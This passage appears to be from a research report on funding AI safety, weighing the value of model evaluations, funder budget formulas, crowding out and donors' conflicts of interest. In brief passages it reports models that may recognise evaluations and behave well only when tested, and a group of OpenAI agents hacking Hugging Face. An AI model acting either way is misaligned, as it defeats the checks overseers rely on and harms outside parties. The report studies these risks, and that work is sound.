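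The imperfect evaluation is worth nothing if the chance of danger before the evaluation is below about 2 percent or above about 41 percent. At 1 percent, a flagged system still has only a 7.5 percent chance of being dangerous, so the lab should deploy whatever the result. At 50 percent, the lab should delay even if the system passes, because it still has an 18 percent chance of being dangerous.

The peak depends on how much harm a dangerous system would do. If the harm were 100 times as great, at −500 instead of −5, the two choices would be equally good at a risk of 0.16 percent. Perfect information at a 1 percent risk would then be worth 0.79 instead of 0.05. Two funders who agree on the odds can therefore disagree about how much evaluations are worth, because one is thinking of a serious accident and the other of extinction.

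To get a budget from these figures, a funder has to put a price on them. Suppose that safe deployment is worth 10 billion dollars, and that Anthropic and OpenAI together face one such decision a year. At a 10 percent risk, perfect information would justify spending at most 5.2 billion dollars a year. Added to the 62 billion estimated earlier for the two companies' other research, that would be 7.7 percent of the total. At a 1 percent risk, the share would be at most 0.8 percent. Both shares cover only research that measures danger.

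### When to stop testing

Suppose each round of testing costs 0.05, catches half of the dangerous systems that earlier rounds missed, and never flags a safe one. If a system has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, the first round is worth 0.26, the second 0.13, the third 0.065 and the fourth 0.03. The lab should pay for three rounds, because the fourth is worth less than it costs. If the chance is 1 percent, the first round is worth only 0.026, so the lab shouldn't pay for any.

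The rule can mislead when the risk is high. At a risk of 50 percent, the first two rounds are worth nothing, because a system that passes both is still too likely to be dangerous. The third round adds 0.075, the fourth 0.16, the fifth 0.08 and the sixth 0.04. Five rounds cost 0.25 and are worth 0.32, but a funder who judged them one at a time would not fund even the first. In such cases a funder has to assess the whole programme, because the return on a small budget does not predict the return on a large one.

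*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) applies the same method to businesses considering an AI system. It recommends against a pilot if the information would be worth less than it costs and the company has no other good reason to run one. One option is a shadow run, in which the company runs the system without using its output. This can reveal errors but not whether the system is worth having, so it is worth paying for only if the company needs to know about the errors or has another reason to do it.

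### If nobody would act on the result

A perfectly accurate evaluation is worth nothing to a lab that would deploy regardless of the result. If the lab in the example ignored half of the warnings, perfect information at a 10 percent risk would be worth 0.26 instead of 0.52. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that companies may override accurate results because of other priorities.

Competition can have the same effect, as the racing models suggest. If a rival is certain to deploy an equally dangerous system, the lab can't prevent the harm by delaying, so knowing about the danger doesn't help it. If the chance that the rival goes ahead is one half, the value of the information falls by half. But publishing a result may matter as much as obtaining it, because if the lab shares its evidence and the rival believes it, both may delay, and the information regains its full value.

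The evidence on whether labs would act is mixed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the latest version of the company's safety policy abandons its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also listed costly steps Anthropic had taken, such as adding strong biological safeguards after worrying results in trials of whether its models could help people make weapons. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a wave of model misbehavior. Labs do respond to some evidence, then, but it is less clear that they would respond to a bad test result alone when a competitor is close behind.

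### Research that removes danger

An evaluation doesn't make a system safer unless somebody uses it to fix the problem. In the example, research that was certain to make the system safe would be worth 0.06 at a 1 percent risk and 0.6 at 10 percent, only slightly more than perfect information. At a 90 percent risk it would be worth 0.8, ten times as much as perfect information. The gap widens because a lab that can only detect danger loses little by shelving the rare bad system, but would have to shelve nearly all its systems if most were dangerous. A funder who becomes more pessimistic should therefore eventually move money from measuring danger to removing it.

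Value-of-information analysis can't tell that funder how much to spend on lowering the risk, because that requires an estimate of how far research lowers it. Gan considers a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay progress by no more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the risk from the most capable model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research would have to halve it almost six times. That would take about 17 months with all of a lab's compute on safety. An evaluation could show the regulator whether the risk was above the ceiling, but it wouldn't lower the risk.

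Information has value here because the regulator has to make its promises before it knows how productive safety research is. If it can be sure only that the research meets the minimum productivity its plan needs, customers lose 13 percent of the value of their services over five years if it keeps both promises. If it knew that productivity matched Gan's main estimate, that loss could fall to 4.1 percent. An experiment that measured how well safety research works could be very valuable, even if it didn't make any model safer.

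### Tests that miss the danger

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

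This is a serious problem for the value of the tests, because if a lab would get the same reassuring result whether or not its models were misaligned, the result gives no information about misalignment and shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the danger. The models' limited capabilities are real evidence of safety, but that evidence will weaken as the models improve. The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but requested no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

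Measuring capabilities is also getting harder. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release, and couldn't establish an upper limit on what it could do. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold is of limited use for decisions if experts with extensive data can't tell which side of it a model is on.

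If every test has the same blind spot, more testing may not help, and the earlier calculation, in which each round catches half of what the others missed, would be much too optimistic. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, and a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested could pass every evaluation. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or has taught them to do well on the benchmarks.

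A weak test can do harm if a lab trusts it too much. Suppose the chance of danger is 30 percent, and a test catches a fifth of dangerous systems and never flags a safe one. A system that passes still has a 26 percent chance of being dangerous, so the lab should delay, which yields 0.2. If the lab treats a pass as proof of safety and deploys, its average result is −0.49.

Better tests would be worth paying for. At a 10 percent risk, a test that never flags a safe system is worth 0.10 if it catches a fifth of dangerous systems and 0.42 if it catches four-fifths. Running the weaker test again adds nothing if it misses the same systems each time. A funder who shares METR's doubts should therefore pay for research into new ways of detecting misalignment before paying for more of the existing tests.

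## How the answer depends on who is paying

Alston and colleagues advise governments to fund research that would benefit society a lot and private investors little. If investors stand to profit from a project, they will probably pay for it themselves, so a government that funds it mostly saves them money.

Suppose a capability project costs $10 million, earns a lab $30 million and is worth another $20 million to the lab's customers. A safety project costs the same and prevents $40 million of expected harm, but only $5 million of that harm would have fallen on the lab. The capability project does more good in total, but a government with $10 million should fund the safety project, because the lab will do the capability work anyway and nobody else will pay for the safety work.

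### What investors already fund

Capability research already has plenty of private money. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in spending on scaling up AI over five years, though much of that will pay for serving customers. An extra $1 billion from a government would add 25 percent to the $4 billion of safety research at Anthropic and OpenAI, but less than 2 percent to the $62 billion a year estimated earlier for their other research.

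The guideline allows public money for some capability research. An AI system for diagnosing diseases of poor countries, for instance, may have few paying customers. Some safety research doesn't need public money, since labs can sell models that follow instructions reliably. Alston and colleagues add that when the market neglects some research but private firms would get most of the gains, a government should use some means other than paying for it. For example, a government could require labs to test their models for misuse at their own expense.

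In an interview, Alexander Berger, who runs the foundation Coefficient Giving, says philanthropy should support work that has a strong ethical case but no "clear market constituency" and perhaps no majority of voters behind it (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). On this view, a foundation makes up for what both governments and markets neglect.

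### Why a small funder needn't copy the ideal split

A funder who believes that safety should get 20 percent of AI research should choose its own split based on what other funders spend. If everyone else gives safety 6 percent, the funder should give it more than 20 percent of its own budget, to bring the overall share closer to 20 percent.

Let others spend $C$ on capability and $S$ on safety, and let the funder have a budget $B$ and a target share $t$. The funder should give safety

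$$x = t\,(C + S + B) - S$$

or nothing if the result is negative, and the whole budget if the result is larger than $B$. At the starting split, $C$ is 94 and $S$ is 6. A funder with 5 units and a target of 10 percent should give safety 0.1 × 105 − 6, or 4.5 units. With a target of 20 percent, the formula gives 15, so all 5 units should go to safety. The table shows how much funders of different sizes should give to safety.

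| Funder's budget | Target of 10% | Target of 20% | Target of a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 6 | 18 | 20 |
| 50 | 9 | 24 | 44 |
| 100 | 14 | 34 | 61 |

A funder with 5 units would give all of them to safety for any target above about 10.5 percent. The methods in earlier sections produce targets of both 12 percent and 83 percent, but this funder doesn't need to know which is right. If the right target is 10 percent and the funder gives safety everything, it overspends by only half a unit.

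A lab that controls all 100 units of its research compute has to be more careful. To reach 20 percent, it has to move 14 units out of capability research, and if it aims for a third when the right share is 10 percent, it misallocates 23 units. A government that sets a minimum share for every lab risks an error that large across the whole industry. Careful estimates of the best split therefore matter much more to labs and regulators than to foundations.

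Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest foundation in the field but is still small by this measure. It is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and bringing people into the field, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Given the $66 billion estimated for research at Anthropic and OpenAI, under the formula it would spend the whole billion on safety at any target above 7.5 percent.

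The new money from AI companies could change this. Berger expects planned stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI to add something like $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, if donors spend a tenth of their new assets each year. Most of that will probably go to causes other than AI research. If all of it went to AI research, the formula would give safety $17 billion with a 20 percent target and $38 billion with a 40 percent target, so donors would need to know which target to use.

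The formula works less well for a single lab among several. Suppose a lab has 30 of the industry's 100 units of research compute, and its rivals devote 6 percent of theirs to safety. To raise the industry's safety share to 20 percent on its own, the lab would have to devote 15.8 units to safety, over half its research compute, and it would soon fall behind. It would do better to push for a rule that also applies to its rivals.

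Small funders can also give too much or too little when they don't coordinate. If two funders have 5 units each and a target of 10 percent, they will together give 9 units when 5 would be enough if each ignores the other, and nothing if each assumes the other will pay. Lightcone Commons, a platform for donors, tries to prevent this by letting several funders split the cost of a project and rely on the same evaluators.

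### If labs cut their own safety work

The formula assumes that other people's spending stays the same. But a lab may do less safety research if a foundation pays for similar work elsewhere. Economists call this crowding out. Suppose a foundation gives 5 units to safety and the labs respond by moving 2.5 of their own from safety to capability. Safety's share then rises to 8.1 percent instead of 10.5. If the labs move all 5, the foundation has in effect paid for capability research.

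Crowding out is most likely where a lab has its own reasons to do the work. A lab will want to prevent embarrassing misuse of its models whether or not a charity helps, so a grant for that purpose may replace some of the lab's own spending. The lab is less likely to pay for research into dangers that would mostly harm other people, so crowding out should be smallest for that research, which also has the strongest case for public money.

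A 2026 incident shows how hard it is to tell how much a grant adds. In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in the nonprofit Redwood Research to help analyse the attack. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. If a foundation hadn't built up Redwood, OpenAI might have paid for more investigators of its own. But an investigation by a company's own staff is a poor substitute for an independent one. Berger says that organisations like Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy, which is plausible, although Berger's foundation provides much of that funding.

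Outside money can also change what researchers work on without changing how much work they do, as Sparger and colleagues suggested for maintenance research in agriculture. A safety team that depends on grants might drop dull but necessary work in favor of whatever its donors prefer.

Gifts can attract other funding as well as replace it. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) describes a programme that matched early Anthropic employees' donations three to one. A foundation could offer a lab similar terms, paying for extra safety research only while the lab maintained its own spending. The foundation would need an audited figure for that spending, which is one use for the compute disclosures Lifland proposes.

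How much good a donor's money does also depends on what other donors give. In July 2026, Coefficient announced a $1 billion gift to GiveWell, which directs money to cost-effective health charities. As *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* points out, GiveWell has also lowered its threshold this year, from 8 to 6 times its benchmark. Another donor's next dollar to a programme near the threshold now does about a quarter less good than before. A large new donor to AI safety could have the same effect on smaller donors, who might then do more good by looking for projects that the large donor won't fund.

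### How much money the field can use

A foundation can't reach its target if it can't find enough good projects to fund. Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety work in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. At the $400,000 per person assumed earlier, a billion dollars a year would pay for 2,500 people, more than twice the 2025 headcount of 1,100.

Funders can commit money faster than they can hire people, but few people work on committing it. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guesses that between 30 and 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Hazell spent only 20 minutes on the count, so it could easily be wrong by half. If it is right and these people direct a billion dollars a year, each is responsible for roughly $17 million to $33 million. Hazell, who used to work at Coefficient, regularly saw good proposals wait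 too long or get rejected because nobody had time to assess them.

Coefficient says that a lack of staff time is the main thing stopping it from doing more. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports the same problem at other large funders. Both organizations are trying to recruit grantmakers, and Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, so their evidence isn't independent. But Coefficient has also acted as though the shortage is real. Its staff explain in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they closed an open call for proposals to free time for seeking out founders and filling gaps themselves, which takes far more work per dollar granted.

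More grantmakers won't help if there is nothing good to fund. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, once wrote that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. By 2026, however, Coefficient saw more promising projects than people to work on them, so in both periods the limit was something other than money.

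Coefficient has responded partly by encouraging grantees to pay higher salaries and buy more compute. Higher pay may bring new people into the field, but it may also just move safety researchers out of the labs. If ten safety researchers leave a lab for charities and the lab can't replace them, the total number of safety researchers stays the same. Those ten may still be more useful outside the lab, where they can criticise the company freely. Coefficient thinks many people at frontier companies could achieve more by starting their own projects, and it has set up Project Tailwind to find and fund founders.

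When a funder has more money than the safety field can use well, the leftover shouldn't go to capability research just because it is available. If safety organisations can use only 2 of the funder's 5 units well this year, the funder can spend the other 3 on malaria or save them. But Coefficient argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive now is worth more than money in two years, and it expects that powerful AI may arrive within a few years.

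### Whether AI can do the work

AI systems might ease the shortage of researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which nine AI agents worked on a safety research problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings with each other. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week.

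Two researchers at $400,000 a year each cost about $15,000 a week, so the agents made roughly four times as much progress for similar money. A funder could conclude that it can now buy safety research without finding researchers. A billion dollars would pay for about 55,000 experiments like this one.

But nobody has 55,000 suitable problems. The problem in this experiment had a score the agents could use to track their progress. Much safety research has no such score, because researchers don't yet know how to measure what they want, such as whether a model would behave well when it could get away with behaving badly. People still have to choose the problems and check that a high score reflects real success. The experiment is good evidence that compute can replace some research labour, but weaker evidence that it can replace the people the field is most short of.

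If AI agents do a growing share of safety research, a lab's decisions about its compute will matter more, and a foundation's ability to pay salaries will matter less. A foundation can pay for compute too, but labs have the strongest models before anyone else and can run them on their own chips.

### How the main funders choose

None of the main funders appears to use a formal method to decide how much AI safety should get. Coefficient Giving comes closest to a stated policy. It divides its money among several "worldviews" (sets of assumptions about ethics, evidence and how to do good) because it finds more than one plausible. One worldview might favour health programmes with measurable results, and another might favour reducing risks to future generations. When Coefficient first explained the idea, it said the shares needn't be equal and left open how to set them. Its *Worldview diversification*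 says that smaller donors may sensibly concentrate on a single area, which agrees with the small-funder formula.

In global health, Coefficient sets a numerical bar for its grants. It used to look for grants that would help people at least 2,000 times as much as giving the same money to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and in 2026 it lowered the bar to 1,000 times. A funder that holds every programme to the same bar is following the rule for the last dollar. But Coefficient doesn't apply the bar to AI safety, so outsiders can't tell whether its last dollar there does more good than its last dollar on malaria.

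According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety grantmakers mostly rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. They use rough calculations for smaller questions, such as how many people will come to a conference. For technical research, Coefficient Giving's *TAIS RFP* (2025) listed 21 areas and marked some as favourites and others as needing an especially strong case. It ranked the areas by judgement and set no budgets for individual areas.

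Coefficient has also made its decisions much faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The foundation approved $10 million for an institute meant to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. At that point, the organizers of a CHNRI exercise with 50 experts would probably still be inviting participants. Speed helps when a researcher is choosing between a grant and a job at a lab, but with so few people involved, one person's mistaken enthusiasm can misdirect a lot of money.

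This informality is easier to defend for a foundation than for a lab. If Coefficient should put its whole AI budget into safety under nearly every plausible target, it loses little by not calculating one. It still has to divide money between AI and other causes, and a more explicit comparison would help with that.

Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes how the research group's Cross-Cause Fund estimates cost-effectiveness in different cause areas and uses a model to recommend how much each should get. *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* argues that returns diminish and that nobody can be sure enough of their moral views to put everything into one cause. The fund's approach is the closest in current philanthropy to the methods in this report, although it divides money among charitable causes and not between safety and capability research. Rethink Priorities discloses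 that it has received grants from Coefficient and from other organisations whose funds it might assess.

Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart employ researchers themselves, and Berger says such institutes have had a hard time keeping staff. Raising their budgets may achieve little if they can't also match what labs pay. Governments have more power through law, which they can use to change the labs' own spending without hiring researchers.

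The OpenAI Foundation can influence the split by making grants and by appointing OpenAI's board, a power that Olson reports it has. Its grants include some for what it calls AI resilience, an area that Berger says overlaps with Coefficient's work. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so a board that moved 1 percent of that to safety would provide $500 million a year, half of what Coefficient plans to give. The foundation could probably do more for safety through its power over the board than through its grants.

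Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 created another group of funders. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, criticises the listing for enriching donors with unusual moral views. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, the company has pledged 5 percent of its shares, and charities are already preparing to expand. The company's gift would be worth $100 billion if Anthropic reached a value of $2 trillion. But Anthropic intends to keep doing its safety research inside the company and to use the gift for other causes, perhaps including help for workers who lose out to AI. The largest new source of money may therefore do little to raise the share of research effort that goes to safety.

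The founders and employees will each decide what to do with their own money. Berger says he has "basically no idea" how much of it Coefficient will receive. Several smaller funders are also growing. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Macroscopic Ventures plans to donate $100 million in 2026 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20 million to $40 million. Nobody sets a split for all these donors together, so the total will depend on how well they keep track of each other.

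### Funders who own part of the companies

Many funders of AI safety would lose money if AI companies did badly. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion. If the foundation paid $100 million for research that led OpenAI to delay a product, and the delay lowered the company's value by 1 percent, the foundation would lose $1.3 billion on its shares. It might fund the research anyway, but it has a reason to prefer safety work that doesn't slow the company down. Anthropic's fund will be a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, so it will have much the same incentive.

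Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' share prices, because the donors who pay for it hold the shares. Mills reports that independent evaluators face distrust over their close ties to the industry and the funders they share with it. This doesn't show that any evaluator has softened its findings, and Redwood investigated OpenAI even though it had taken Coefficient's money. But a charity that hopes for a large gift from Anthropic's staff may hesitate to call for measures that would halve Anthropic's value.

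A funder can reduce the conflict by selling its shares, which would also protect its grantees from a crash. This was one of the subjects of the Effective Altruism Forum's Funding Strategy Week in November 2026. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely frontier labs are to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years, and suspects that long-standing donors such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn are also heavily exposed to AI. One commenter had asked Claude, which estimated a 10 percent chance, but the commenter would have guessed higher.

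Another commenter reasonably suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth far less if AI had stalled. If share prices fall because progress has slowed, the money disappears when there is less need for it, and if progress speeds up, donors become richer as the danger grows. But Anthropic's donors could also lose most of their money while AI remained as dangerous as before. Chen imagines this happening if the government shut down Anthropic in favour of a competitor's AI.

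Even a 10 percent chance of such a fall is a serious risk for a charity that has hired staff on the promise of future grants, since it can't easily cut its payroll by four-fifths. Donors can guard against this by selling enough shares now to cover several years of grants. Coefficient's recent grants to Redwood and Epoch AI cover two and three years respectively, so both have some time to find other money if the next round of donations doesn't come.
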